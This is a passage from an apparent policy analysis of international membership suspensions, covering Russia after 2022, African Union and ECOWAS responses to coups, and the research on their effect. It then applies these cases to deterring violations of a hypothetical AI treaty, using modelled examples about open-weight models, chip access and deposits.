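Russia has also turned to other partners, though not only because it was excluded. It agreed with China to build a research station on the Moon in March 2021, almost a year before the invasion. Sasha Glazov, a particle physicist in Hamburg who comes from Dubna, expects young Russian physicists to look to China and other Asian countries. He warns that some may instead use their skills for the military. He also thinks experiments inside Russia are less interesting than those at CERN, so particle physicists who lose access to CERN have alternatives, but worse ones.

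### Access to the European Court of Human Rights

Individuals can bring cases against their governments at the European Court of Human Rights if those governments have accepted the European Convention on Human Rights. Russia ceased to be a party to the convention on 16 September 2022, six months after the Council of Europe expelled it. The Council's *Resolution CM/Res(2022)3* (2022) still allows the Court to judge anything Russia did before that date and requires Russia to carry out the judgments. About 17,000 cases against Russia were pending at the time.

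Russians whom the police torture today cannot take their cases to the Court in Strasbourg, and Ukrainians whom Russian soldiers have harmed since September 2022 cannot bring complaints against Russia there. Members of the assembly knew about part of this loss when they voted. Jacques Maire, a French member, wrote that his liberal group would vote for expulsion "with a heavy heart" because Russians would lose the Court's protection (ALDE-PACE (2022)).

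How much protection they lost is debatable. Russia had often paid the compensation that the Court ordered without changing the practices behind the violations. In June 2022 it passed a law barring enforcement of any Court judgment that took effect after 15 March. In July 2025, when the Court held Russia responsible for grave abuses in Ukraine, the Kremlin said it would ignore the ruling.

After expelling Russia, the Council of Europe tried to preserve some of its duties. Russia remained a party to the Council's treaties that are open to non-members, including one on corruption, and the Council's anti-corruption monitors could still examine how Russia applied that treaty. In 2023 Russia left the corruption treaty too. Expulsion had ended most of Russia's duties, and Russia was free to give up this one at any time. Suspending a state's rights without ending its membership, as the OPCW's members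 did with Syria, avoids this problem.

### Coercion, protection and condemnation

Exclusion did not make Russia end the war, which continued for years after the decisions of 2022. This is unsurprising, because Russia was already bearing heavy casualties and much larger economic sanctions. Most of the bodies also did not specify how Russia could return. The Council of Europe urged Russia to stop its aggression immediately, but once expelled, Russia could return only by applying again as a new member. Gerson Sher, who spent half a century promoting scientific cooperation with the Soviet Union and its successors, expects relations to resume when the war ends, but CERN has not promised this.

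Exclusion did more to protect the institutions. Russian officials can no longer vote when the Council of Europe's governments supervise judgments against Russia, although they may still attend to give information. CERN reduced the risk that its knowledge would help institutes that work for the Russian military, but some of that risk remains because CERN still has a link with JINR. Keeping Russia in the space station partnership, however, protected the station, because expelling Russia might have wrecked it.

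The measures were most successful as condemnation. Ninety-three governments publicly voted to suspend Russia from the Human Rights Council, though 58 abstained, and no member of PACE voted to keep Russia in the Council of Europe. But other bodies soon signalled that they would still work with Russia. In the same week of July 2026, NASA's administrator watched a launch from the Russian-run base at Baikonur and Falkov toured ITER, which he called "a unique space of trust". European Pravda's *The unpeaceful atom* (2026), a Ukrainian criticism of Russia's role in such projects, had argued in January that Russia's place in ITER should at least be open to political debate.

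By December 2026 Russia had not won back its seat on ICAO's council, and there was no sign of its return to CERN or the Council of Europe. Its place in ITER and the space station was secure. Governments had mostly excluded Russia where they lost little by it. The Mars mission is the exception, and it shows that they will sometimes accept a long delay and a large expense, at least in the first weeks after an invasion. A secret training run would be less visible than an invasion, and the other members of an AI treaty might not be willing to accept as much delay or expense to punish it.

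## How often suspension changes behaviour: regional organisations and coups

Syria's case alone cannot give a success rate for suspension, but coups supply many more cases. Soldiers who seize power usually announce it on television, so the violation is easy to see and to date. Several organisations wrote down in advance how they would respond to a coup, and they have often responded that way. *The Reputational Consequences of IO Membership Suspension for Democratic Backsliding* (von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, 2024), an early draft of work for a book, counts 104 suspensions worldwide between 1939 and 2022, excluding those for unpaid dues. More than half followed a coup, a rigged election or some other retreat from democracy. The suspended states mostly lost their vote and their place at meetings, and sometimes faced economic sanctions as well.

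### The rules on coups

| Organisation | What triggers suspension | Who decides |
| --- | --- | --- |
| African Union (AU) | A government takes power through a coup, mercenaries or rebels, or refuses to leave after losing a fair election | Peace and Security Council of 15 members, or the assembly of all members |
| ECOWAS, the West African bloc | An abrupt end to democracy, or massive human rights violations | Heads of state, who must be unanimous to add economic sanctions or use force |
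| Organization of American States (OAS) | Force overthrows a democratic government, and diplomacy fails to restore it | General Assembly, by two-thirds |
| Commonwealth, mostly former British colonies | Serious or persistent violation of its political values, including a coup | A small group of foreign ministers |

The AU has the most developed rules. Hardt and Sasley (2018), in *Regional Organization Rules on Membership Suspension*, trace its power to suspend to Article 30 of its founding act. Its predecessor, the Organisation of African Unity, had no explicit power to suspend members and took little interest in how their rulers had come to power. A later charter, in force since 2012, also bars people who carried out a coup from standing in the election that follows.

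The AU's rules are much weaker against presidents who stay in office too long. According to Corda's *In-Group We Trust, No More?* (2026), an early draft of the charter explicitly covered violations of term limits, but Uganda and other states vetoed the wording. In Guinea, for example, the AU kept silent in 2020 when President Alpha Condé changed the constitution so that he could run for a third term, but it suspended the country when soldiers overthrew him in 2021.

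The Commonwealth has repeatedly suspended members. It suspended Nigeria in 1995, after the military government executed Ken Saro-Wiwa and eight other activists, and readmitted it in 1999 when it returned to civilian rule. It suspended Pakistan after Pervez Musharraf's coup in 1999, readmitted it in 2004 while Musharraf was still president, and suspended it again in 2007 after he declared a state of emergency.

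### Which states escape

Organisations do not always suspend members that break a written rule. *The Punishment Phase* (von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, 2014) counted between 55 and 105 cases of political backsliding a year from 1980 to 2007, and organisations suspended a member in only about two of each year's cases. Nearly all the cases involved worsening human rights or a state of emergency, and few were coups, so the low rate mainly reflects how organisations treat vaguer violations.

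Suspension is much more common after coups, at least in Africa. According to *The AU prepares to wield the stick with more rigorous sanctions*, a 2022 article by the Institute for Security Studies, an African research organisation, the AU's Peace and Security Council had handled 22 cases since 2005 and suspended the state in 20 of them (91 percent). This figure slightly overstates how consistently the AU suspends states, because it leaves out cases that the council chose not to treat as violations. Corda names Zimbabwe in 2017, where the army forced out Robert Mugabe, as one that went unpunished.

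In *Credible Commitments?* (2019), von Borzyskowski and Vabulas used worldwide data from 1980 to 2010 to study which states avoid suspension. They found that members protect states that matter to them, particularly oil-rich ones. Large organisations and those with demanding voting rules also suspend less often, because more governments can block the decision.

Chad fits the pattern. When its president died in April 2021, the army installed his son, although the constitution gave the post to the head of the national assembly. Chad produces oil and was an important military partner against jihadist groups. The African Union (AU) cited the security situation and did not suspend Chad. When the AU suspended Guinea later that year, critics accused it of double standards.

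### What happens to suspended states

A coup damages a country's reputation whether or not anyone suspends it. To isolate the added effect of suspension, von Borzyskowski and Vabulas used political risk scores from 1984 to 2017 that a commercial firm sells to investors. They compared each country with itself in other years, controlling for its economy and any recent war or political backsliding. In the year of a suspension, a country's score was 2.7 points lower on a 100-point scale. The effect was concentrated in poorer countries and in regimes between democracy and autocracy. The score for investment risk alone also fell, but that result did not hold in a second analysis that accounted for which states break the rules.

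The true effect may be smaller still. The analysis puts coups and badly run elections in the same category of violation, and organisations tend to suspend states for the worst violations, so some of the 2.7 points could be investors' reaction to the coup rather than the suspension. The same doubt applies to another finding, that suspended states are more likely to face further sanctions. In 2012, for example, three organisations suspended Guinea-Bissau in April and the UN Security Council imposed sanctions in May, but all four were responding to the same coup.

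Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas found that suspension did not shorten the time to the next election, raise a country's democracy score or reduce civil war. Human rights were worse in suspended states, though the researchers think this probably reflects the turmoil that led to the suspension.

This is the most direct test of whether suspension speeds a return to elections, but it is not a strong one. It compares suspended states with other states in general, most of which had not had a coup, and the listed controls do not include the coup itself. Since coups usually delay elections, a suspension that brought elections forward a little might appear to have no effect. Comparing coups that led to suspension with coups that did not would be better, but in Africa the second group is tiny because the AU has suspended states so consistently.

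Corda examines whether sanctions meant to restore democracy work better when the target's own regional organisation takes part. The data cover Africa from 1990 to 2021 and include 261 country-years (one country in one year) with such sanctions in force. The main analysis uses the 174 with complete information. A country-year counts as a success if the sanctions achieved all or part of their aim or ended in a negotiated settlement.

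The odds of success were about four times as high when an African organisation was involved as when only outsiders, such as the United States and the European Union, imposed the sanctions. If outsiders alone succeeded in 10 percent of years, for example, adding an African organisation would raise that to about 31 percent. Harsher sanctions, which restricted both trade and finance, succeeded no more often than milder ones.

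Corda attributes the difference to legitimacy. A ruler can dismiss American sanctions as foreign meddling, but it is harder to say that about neighbours enforcing a rule the country itself accepted. African organisations also send mediators and let the ruler save face, but they settle for less in return. Their involvement was associated with better political rights, such as elections and party competition, but not with better civil liberties.

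The result does not isolate the effect of suspension. Outside powers applied their own sanctions in every case involving an African organisation except Comoros in 2007 and 2008, which was too little to analyse separately. African organisations may also have picked easier cases. They mostly act on coups, which a government can put right by holding an election, while outsiders also act on long-running repression, as in Zimbabwe, where success would require a different kind of government. Corda's model accounts for which countries attract sanctions, but not for who chooses to join in.

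Their advantage disappeared after 2014. Corda blames inconsistency that began that year, when neither the AU nor ECOWAS suspended Burkina Faso after its president fell from power. This is plausible, but the data end in 2021, only months after Guinea and Sudan were suspended, so those suspensions had little time to succeed.

### The fall and rise of African coups

The Institute for Security Studies reports that Africa averaged 2.2 coups a year between 1960 and 1989, 1.6 in the 1990s and 0.8 between 2000 and 2019. Its 2022 article attributes most of the decline to the AU. *Why aren't sanctions preventing coups in Africa?* (Soumahoro, 2023), by another of the institute's researchers, puts the average at 1.8 by November 2023. Between June 2019 and August 2023 the AU suspended six states: Sudan and Mali (twice each), Guinea, Burkina Faso, Niger and Gabon.

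The AU cannot have caused the first part of the fall, because it did not exist until 2002. The second part came after the AU adopted its rules, but by then the Cold War had ended, so the superpowers had less reason to prop up friendly officers. More countries held contested elections, and many economies were growing faster. Chance may also explain some of the difference, because averages of 1.6 coups a year over ten years and 0.8 over twenty each come to only about 16 coups.

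The rise in coups also does not prove that suspension is useless, because a count of coups cannot show how many more there might have been without the rule. The AU's basic rule was the same in 2021 as in 2010, so something else must have changed. Jihadist insurgencies had discredited elected governments in the Sahel, the dry belt south of the Sahara, and Russia was offering juntas military help. Soumahoro thinks uneven enforcement also weakened the deterrent.

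### Elections that the coup leader wins

Togo is the standard example of success. President Gnassingbé Eyadéma died in February 2005 after 38 years in power, and the army installed his son Faure while the lawful successor was abroad. ECOWAS imposed sanctions within two weeks, and the AU followed. Faure stepped down three weeks after taking office. The EU, acting alone in the 1990s, had failed to push Eyadéma towards reform.

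The organisations obtained an election in April, but Faure ran in it and won. No AU rule at the time barred him from running. He was out of office for about ten weeks and was still governing Togo 20 years later. Corda identifies some real gains, including moves towards national reconciliation and a somewhat freer political system.

Gabon followed much the same course, even though the AU by then had a rule against it. General Brice Oligui Nguema seized power in August 2023, and the AU immediately suspended the country. He won a presidential election in April 2025 with more than 90 percent of the vote, and the AU readmitted Gabon the same month. Guinea's coup leader, Mamadi Doumbouya, won an election in December 2025. He addressed the UN General Assembly as president the following September, according to Afriquinfos' *81è AG des Nations Unies* (2026).

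Whether suspension succeeded in these cases depends on its aim. It may have helped get countries back to holding elections, but it failed to make sure that nobody gains from a coup, and other officers will have noticed that some people still did.

### Three states leave ECOWAS

Mali had coups in 2020 and 2021, Burkina Faso had two in 2022, and Niger had one in July 2023. ECOWAS suspended Mali and Burkina Faso, but it also used much stronger measures. In January 2022, after Mali's rulers put off elections, its neighbours closed their borders and froze the country's assets at the regional central bank. They lifted the sanctions six months later. After the coup in Niger, ECOWAS closed borders, stopped financial transactions and threatened to send troops to restore the elected president, Mohamed Bazoum. Nigeria cut off Niger's main supply of electricity.

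The three juntas formed a defence pact, the Alliance of Sahel States, in September 2023, and announced in January 2024 that they were leaving ECOWAS. In February 2024, ECOWAS lifted most of its sanctions on Niger and asked the juntas to reconsider. They still left on 29 January 2025, when their one-year notice period ended.

von Borzyskowski and Vabulas (2026), in *Why do Countries Walk Away from International Organizations?*, describe the withdrawal as an effort to save face. The juntas could present themselves as having walked out. Soumahoro adds that the economic sanctions hurt ordinary people and made ECOWAS so unpopular that many citizens rallied to the soldiers.

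The three countries also lost fairly little by leaving. They stayed in the West African monetary union, so they kept their currency and many of their trade links. Russia supplied fighters, and in August 2026 Russian paramilitaries helped Niger's ruler, General Abdourahamane Tiani, put down a mutiny, according to New Vision's *AU condemns foiled mutiny in Niger* (2026). Bazoum was still in detention at the time.

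All three states remained in the AU, which had suspended them but had not closed any borders or threatened an invasion. Afriquinfos' *Dialogue UA-Mali* (2026) reports that the head of the AU's Commission travelled to Bamako in July 2026 to try to bring Mali back by diplomacy. Penalties harsher than suspension are not the only reason states leave, however. The same three governments announced in March 2025 that they were quitting the Francophonie, the organisation of French-speaking countries, which had imposed no blockade either. Hostility to France and its allies probably explains part of both departures.

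A treaty body should expect some suspended members to leave, as North Korea left the IAEA, but withdrawals from international organisations are uncommon. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas count 387 between 1914 and 2022, or three to four a year. Organisations with tough enforcement did not lose members more often than others. About half of the states that withdrew later returned, often after a change of government. Greece, for example, left the Council of Europe in 1969, before the other members could vote to suspend it, and rejoined in 1974 after its junta fell.

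### Suspensions since October 2025

The AU has kept applying its rule. It suspended Madagascar after a coup in October 2025, and both the AU and ECOWAS suspended Guinea-Bissau after another on 26 November. A year later, the soldiers in Guinea-Bissau had postponed the promised elections indefinitely and were tightening their repression, according to *Guinée-Bissau : un an après le putsch, les militaires verrouillent le pouvoir* (Ndong, 2026). Their new constitution might also keep the president they overthrew, Umaro Sissoco Embaló, from running again (Ouitona, 2026, *Guinée-Bissau : Embaló revient*).

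Sudan gives some evidence that suspended rulers care about their status. General Abdel Fattah al-Burhan led the coup of October 2021, and the country has been at war since 2023. In October 2026 he asked the AU's chairperson to restore Sudan's full membership, according to allAfrica's *AU Commission Chairperson Expected to Visit Sudan to Discuss Membership* (2026). He still wanted recognition after five years of suspension, but not enough to give up power.

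### Coups that never happened

Like the record of cuts in nuclear aid, the record of suspensions after coups leaves out everyone whom the threat deterred. This omission can greatly distort estimates of how often suspension changes behaviour.

Suppose that officers in 100 countries would seize power if they expected no penalty. The threat of suspension deters coups in 50 of those countries. Officers in the other 50 seize power, and in five of these they give it up after their countries are suspended. A researcher who looked only at suspensions would find a success rate of 10 percent, although the rule had prevented or reversed 55 of the 100 coups.

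Now suppose that the prospect of suspension deters nobody. All 100 groups of officers seize power, and ten later give it up. The researcher would again find a success rate of 10 percent, even though the rule had prevented no coups. The researcher therefore cannot use the success rate of imposed penalties to tell a strong deterrent from a useless one.

Officers who go ahead with a coup are likely to be those who care least about suspension or who expect to win an election afterwards, so penalties will fail more often against them than against a typical government. Defenders of suspension can fairly cite this to explain its poor results, but it is not evidence that the threat of suspension deters coups.

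A second selection effect may make suspension look more effective than it is. Organisations avoid punishing the states they need most, which are probably also the hardest to influence. They may also be readier to suspend states where the penalty seemed to work before. In the 2014 study, a country that had lost its membership rights, reformed and regained them was 29 percentage points more likely to be suspended after backsliding again, though the data included only two such countries.

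To measure deterrence, researchers would have to compare countries that were equally prone to coups but faced different risks of suspension. For example, they could compare the years before and after each regional body adopted its suspension rule. Even then, governments tend to adopt such rules when they have already turned against coups, so the effect of the rule would be hard to separate from the effect of that change in attitude.

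### Applying the evidence to AI

The findings on who gets punished should apply best to AI treaties, because they concern how governments behave when they have to penalise a fellow member. Members of an AI treaty would probably protect a state that supplied them with chips or models, much as members of other organisations have protected oil producers. The AU could act more quickly on coups than on vaguer violations because everyone knew what had happened and when. Other governments would not know this about a secret training run, which is another reason to make a missed deadline the trigger for suspension.

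Outside support seems likely to matter in any field. In Corda's data, the odds of success were about a quarter as high when the target usually voted with China and Russia at the United Nations. Those votes are a rough sign of who might help a sanctioned government. For a state suspended from an AI regime, such support would be part of its outside option.

The apparent successes are harder to apply to AI treaties, because they depended on coup leaders' need for recognition. A regional organisation can help a general who has just seized power to persuade other governments to treat him as president. An established government that breaks an AI treaty already has embassies, a seat at the United Nations and a place at summits, so losing a vote in the treaty's organisation would not call its right to govern into question.

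The demands would differ too. Togo's and Gabon's rulers could satisfy their neighbours by holding and winning an election, which let them keep the power they had seized. An AI treaty body would ask a violator to stop the forbidden work and give up the model it had trained, and the violator may have no face-saving way to comply while keeping its advantage.

On the other hand, an AI regime could withhold much more than a seat at meetings. Corda found that harsher sanctions worked no better, so a larger loss may not bring more compliance, but this may only be because governments save their harshest measures for the most stubborn targets. A ministry that would hardly notice a lost vote might well be affected by losing the computers it runs on, and the African suspensions did not test that.

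## When the loss is large enough to deter leading and lagging states

Whether the threat of losing an AI treaty's benefits deters a government depends on how much it would lose, how likely the loss is, and what it hopes to gain by cheating.

### The deterrence condition

A government that breaks a treaty usually gains something soon and risks losing its benefits later. The threat of suspension deters it if the expected loss is larger than the gain. To find the expected loss, take the yearly value of the benefits, add it up over the years of suspension, and multiply by the chance that the other members catch the violation and impose the penalty. Losses in distant years count for less, since most governments care more about next year than about the year after the next election. In symbols, the threat deters if

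p × B × (δ + δ² + ... + δ^T) > G

- p is the chance that the other members catch the violation and suspend the state.
- B is the yearly value of the benefits above the outside option, meaning what the state could still get elsewhere.
- δ (delta) is the yearly discount factor. If δ is 0.9, losing a dollar next year matters as much as losing 90 cents today.
- T is the length of the suspension in years.
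- G is the gain from the violation.

The probability that a violator is suspended, p, depends on both detection and the members' vote. If inspectors have a 70 percent chance of finding a secret training run, and the members then have a 70 percent chance of voting for suspension, p is only about 0.5.

The condition is crude because it measures everything, including national security, on a single scale and assumes that the violator keeps its gain even if it is caught. Nobody can observe p or G directly, and the record of past suspensions is a poor guide to them because it omits the violations that the threat of suspension prevented. But the condition still shows which changes would matter most.

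### A worked example with invented numbers

Suppose a lagging state receives benefits worth $4 billion a year more than anything it could get elsewhere, and a secret training run would gain it $3 billion. It thinks there is a 50 percent chance that the others will catch it and suspend it for five years, and its discount factor is 0.9. The discount factors for the five years (0.90, 0.81, 0.73, 0.66 and 0.59) add up to about 3.69. The expected loss is 0.5 × $4 billion × 3.69, or about $7.4 billion, which is more than the $3 billion gain, so the state should comply.

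If open-weight models replaced three quarters of the value, B would fall to $1 billion a year and the expected loss to $1.8 billion, so the state would gain by cheating. The threat would no longer deter the state once these models replaced about 59 percent of the value.

Unreliable suppliers also weaken the threat. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance each year that the supplier will cut off a complying state for reasons of its own, as happened to foreign users of two American models in June 2026, and that it never restores access. The state would then have an 80 percent chance of still having access after one year and a 33 percent chance after five. Suspension cannot take away access the state would have lost anyway, so the expected loss from suspension falls from $7.4 billion to $4.1 billion. If each arbitrary cutoff lasted only a year, the expected loss would be $5.9 billion, so a supplier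 that quickly restores access keeps more of its leverage.

| Case | Yearly net benefit | Expected loss | Gain from violating | Does the threat deter? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lagging state with reliable access | $4 billion | $7.4 billion | $3 billion | Yes |
| Open-weight models replace three quarters of the value | $1 billion | $1.8 billion | $3 billion | No |
| 20 percent yearly chance of an arbitrary, permanent cut | $4 billion | $4.1 billion | $3 billion | Yes |
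| Both problems together | $1 billion | $1.0 billion | $3 billion | No |
| Leading state | $0.5 billion | $0.9 billion | $50 billion | No |

Drafters could try to compensate with longer suspensions, but the expected loss grows more slowly than the length of the suspension. Doubling the first state's suspension to ten years raises its expected loss by 59 percent, to $11.7 billion, whereas doubling the chance of suspension doubles the loss. Longer suspensions matter even less to a ruler who expects to lose power soon. With a discount factor of 0.6, the expected loss from the original five-year suspension would be only $2.8 billion, and the ruler would cheat.

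The leading state, by contrast, would gain more than 50 times its expected loss. Even if the others were certain to catch it and suspended it permanently, it would lose only $4.5 billion.

### Open-weight models as the outside option

In early December 2026, the best open-weight model was about three months behind the best model that the public could pay to use. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured how much earlier a closed model, whose weights the developer keeps private, had first reached each open-weight model's score on an index of general ability. China's Kimi K3.1 Pro had a score that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

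The lag grows until someone releases a better open-weight model. Kimi was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November. Several major open-weight models since 2024 were two to six months behind at release, so the present gap is not unusual. Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with models they had not released. If a treaty gave members access to such models, they would lose more by being suspended.

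The gap is wider in cybersecurity, where Barry found a lag of six to seven months in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, written for the research group Epoch AI in October. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in Epoch AI's newsletter, *The Epoch Brief*, that the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.3 scored 160, between closed models released in March and April. The best closed models had reached 171. Some of these scores come from only a few tests. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, by the British government's AI Security Institute, places two slightly older open-weight models four to seven months behind. Through most of 2025 the institute had measured a lag of six to ten months.

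Test scores may make open-weight models look better than they are. *How far behind are open models?*, an earlier analysis of 17 tests, found that they lagged by four to six months on tests with public questions but eight to ten months on tests with private ones. One likely reason is that developers can train their models on public questions, deliberately or not. Epoch AI also gave models realistic tasks from its own work, such as data analysis and designing graphics. Mantell and Stewart report that closed models did best on the well-defined tasks, and that open-weight models struggled even with those.

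Converting a lag into money requires another invented assumption, which is that the value of the best available model doubles every year. A model three months behind would then provide 84 percent of the best model's value, and one ten months behind would provide 56 percent. If the lagging state's $4 billion came entirely from hosted access, losing that access would deter the state only if open-weight models were more than about nine months behind. The lag appears smaller than that on the public scores and close to it on the private tests. For most purposes, losing hosted access to models already on general sale therefore looks like a weak penalty.

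The outside option could also get worse. *Beijing Wants to Lock Down AI. Washington Should Open It Up* (Jamison, 2026) cites reports that China is considering tighter controls on exports of its most advanced models. A state that had already downloaded Kimi could keep using it. But if Chinese companies stopped releasing new weights, a suspended state would have to rely on American open-weight models, which are about twice as far behind.

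### When a few months matter

A three-month lag will hardly matter to a ministry that uses AI to translate letters, but it may matter to a cybersecurity agency, which is competing with attackers. Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3 could write working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. The model identified the flaws from repairs that had not yet reached users (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, *The Epoch Brief*, 2026). An agency with only the same open-weight model would have no head start over criminals who had downloaded it. Six months of access to a better model could let the agency find and repair many of the flaws first.

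Small lags also matter when a new model can do something the last one could not. Interconnects, a newsletter about AI models, argues that the best closed models keep making more valuable tasks possible, so open-weight models are always catching up. If a new model can design a useful drug, the first company to use it may get the patent, and a rival that gets the same ability three months later may get nothing. In that case, the value of the best model depends on who else has it, so my invented doubling rule would understate what a suspended state loses.

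Research on AI itself may be the most important case, because developers increasingly use models to help build the next generation. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published in December 2026, describes a dispute over what happens if models become able to build their successors without human help. One side expects this to give the front-runner a decisive lead, and the other expects gradual effects. If the first side is right, losing access for a few months could leave a state permanently behind. But few lagging states are trying to build frontier models, and those that are would probably be the ones that most worried the treaty's other members.

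### Chips and computing power

Anyone may copy an open-weight model, but each user still needs chips to run it. According to Bogaart and colleagues, 72 percent of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States, about 10 percent to China, and the remaining 18 percent to all other countries. A lagging state that lost access to the pooled compute would often have to rent machines from one of the two leading states or from a company that bought its chips from them.

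Losing the right to buy new chips would hurt a suspended state more each year. Bogaart and colleagues report that the amount of new computing capacity doubles every nine months. If that continued for three years, the rest of the world would be adding about 16 times as much per quarter as when the suspension began, while the suspended state would still be using its old chips.

American controls on China provide the best evidence of how well governments can deny chips to a determined buyer, and chips still get through. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026), in *No Red Flags*, estimate that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts of power, more than a large nuclear reactor produces, ended up in China. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports that trade data suggest smugglers moved about $3 billion of chips through Malaysia alone. China has more money and a larger chip industry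 than any state a treaty body would be likely to suspend. A smaller state would have less help from smugglers, but it would also need fewer chips.

Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that chips are not a permanent bottleneck. It cites smuggling, as well as developers such as China's DeepSeek, which built a competitive model cheaply by using memory more efficiently and training on synthetic data. It also argues that much of the value of AI will come from small, widely used models. These are good reasons to expect a suspended state to cope, but weaker reasons to expect it to catch up, because states with plenty of chips can adopt the same efficient methods. A suspended government could manage with the chips it has if it wants a decent model for its schools, but not if it wants to compete at the frontier.

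Jamison adds that restrictions encourage rival suppliers, who tend to stay in business afterwards. The penalty would then weaken as the suspension went on. If the lagging state in the example made up 30 percent of its remaining loss each year, its expected loss would be $4.4 billion instead of $7.4 billion. Every other member could also turn to the new suppliers, so the next threat of suspension would be weaker.

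### Stricter rules need larger penalties

The gain from cheating depends partly on what the treaty forbids. A modest benefit might be enough to secure compliance with a rule that developers must test their models, because a government gives up little by following it, but a government would give up much more under a ban on frontier training.

*Climate Clubs* (2015), by the economist William Nordhaus, models a similar relationship in a group of countries that agree on a minimum carbon price and put a uniform tariff on imports from countries outside the group. Without the tariff, countries preferred to stay out and let others cut emissions. At a moderate carbon price, tariffs of a few percent were enough to create a large and stable club. As the carbon price rose, keeping countries in required a higher tariff, and at the highest price in the model even a 10 percent tariff left many outside.

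The same should hold for an AI treaty. Benefits large enough to enforce testing may be far too small to enforce a ban. Nordhaus's club also has an advantage that an AI treaty would lack. A country that imposes a small tariff often gains from it, while a company that cuts off a suspended member loses a customer.

### What a leading state could lose

Suspending benefits arguably cannot work as a penalty against the United States. American companies would supply most of the benefits in an AI treaty, and the other members cannot punish a supplier by withholding its own products. The United States could also retaliate by cutting the other members off, much as it withheld its funding from the International Atomic Energy Agency in 1982.

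The argument holds for hosted models and pooled compute, but it leaves out the benefits that even a leading state gets from others. Each of these benefits would be awkward to withhold, however.

Inputs for making chips are the most obvious benefit to withhold. American developers depend on machines from the Netherlands and factories in Taiwan. China also supplies more than 5 percent of the equipment and materials that American chipmakers use, and has about 90 percent of the rare earths that chips require (Ruberry, 2026, *New report shows US chip industry's reliance on China*). Losing even a small input can stop a factory if nobody else makes it. A treaty could promise these supplies on condition of compliance. But Taiwan relies on the United States for its defence, and the Dutch government would risk its relations with an ally. Neither would be likely to vote to suspend American access, so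 p would be small even if B were large.

Foreign markets are worth a great deal to AI companies. Jamison points out that users abroad also supply data and feedback that help developers improve their models. Members could therefore respond to an American violation by buying from other suppliers. They would be more willing to do this if they had good alternatives, such as open-weight models, although those models also make it harder to penalise a lagging state.

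A leading state would also get information from inspections. The United States might learn more about Chinese laboratories from a treaty body than from its own spies. But if the body stopped sharing its reports with Washington, American officials would have to guess what China was doing and might race ahead in case the worst guess was right. A suspended leading state could also lose its say in writing the rules, though a government already breaking the limits has less reason to care how the others revise them. Chatham House notes that controls on AI infrastructure work only while Washington or Beijing is willing to maintain them, so the others could hardly write useful rules without the state they had suspended.

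### Why China has more to lose than the United States

China is a leading state too, but it lacks chips. Stewart cites Epoch AI research showing that China is more exposed than the United States to disruptions in the supply of semiconductors. A treaty could therefore offer China access to chips.

Rhodium Group estimates how many times more compute the United States would have than Chinese firms in 2030 under two scenarios. In one, the United States lets Chinese firms rent computing power through large American cloud companies. In the other, it strictly enforces its controls on chips and rented compute.

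| Growth of China's own chip production | Chinese firms may rent American compute | Strict controls |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Slow | 5 times | 17 times |
| Fast | 3 times | 5 times |

If American capacity were the same in both scenarios, Chinese firms would lose about 70 percent of their compute in moving from the first to the second if domestic production grew slowly, and 40 percent if it grew fast. Rented compute is also easy to switch off. A treaty that promised it to China would therefore give the other members a serious penalty to use against China, though the penalty would weaken as Chinese factories improved.

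Neither the US nor the Chinese government is moving towards such a bargain. In November the US Commerce Department closed a loophole that had let Chinese developers rent American chips in overseas data centres. According to Rhodium Group, Beijing is trying to become self-reliant by doing without American chips.

### Joint facilities, concessions and deposits

A treaty could also give a leading state something new to lose if it broke the rules, such as access to a joint facility where several members supply essential parts and the most advanced training takes place. But members that supply essential parts are also hard to expel, as Russia's secure place in the ITER fusion project suggests. The larger difficulty is getting the leading state to rely on the facility. The United States already has most of the world's AI compute at home, so exclusion would hurt it only if it had first moved its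 best work abroad or closed its own sites.

Aarne and Petrie suggest that lagging states could instead offer a leading state concessions to persuade it to join an agreement that would otherwise treat both sides equally. Lagging states could also withdraw ongoing concessions, such as favourable access to minerals or markets, if the leading state cheated. The concessions would have to be large, though, and lagging states might resent rewarding the strongest state for following rules that protect everyone.

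Deposits avoid some of these problems because the leading state would supply the penalty itself, by placing money or equipment with a third party and forfeiting it after a violation. In the invented example, the leading state gains $50 billion from cheating and faces a 50 percent chance of suspension. Its lost benefits are only $0.9 billion, so the deposit would have to be worth about $98 billion. That is the price of just over three million Nvidia H100 chips, at roughly $31,000 each in 2025.

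Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, examine deposits for a related purpose. They ask how the United States could convince its rivals that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival, and they identify three difficulties with deposits:

1. If the third party returns the deposit on a fixed date, the depositor can wait until then and break its promise the next day.
2. A deposit large enough to deter may be too large for any government to accept. It may also become trivial if AI makes the depositor much richer.
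3. A state with powerful AI might be able to take its deposit back by force.

Their most practical answer to the first difficulty is to deposit chips. The United States could keep a large number of them in a country it does not control and use them over a network. It would benefit from the chips for as long as it kept its promise, so the deposit would need no return date. If it broke the promise, the host could seize or destroy them. For the second difficulty, they suggest increasing the deposit as the American economy grows, and for the third, having the holder destroy the deposit as soon as it notices an attack.

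Chips would make a good deposit for an AI treaty because members could also monitor how the owner used them. But chips age quickly, so the owner would have to keep replacing them to maintain the deposit's value. The host would also need protection from American pressure, and the United States would need protection from a host that invented a violation to keep the chips. Patell and Guest themselves think it very unlikely that the United States would agree today to give up so much sovereignty.

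### When a violation promises a decisive advantage

The deterrent effect of suspension has an upper limit. If the other members are certain to catch the violator and suspend it permanently, the sum in brackets approaches δ/(1 − δ), which is 9 when δ is 0.9. The largest possible loss is then nine times the yearly benefit, or $36 billion for the lagging state with $4 billion a year at stake.

Some violations might offer much more, and a large enough prize can outweigh the loss of any fixed benefit. Patell and Guest discuss a "decisive strategic advantage", meaning the ability to get one's way indefinitely across all forms of power. Suppose a government valued that at $10 trillion, another invented figure, and thought a secret project had a 1 percent chance of achieving it. The expected gain would be $100 billion, nearly three times the largest loss the treaty could impose.

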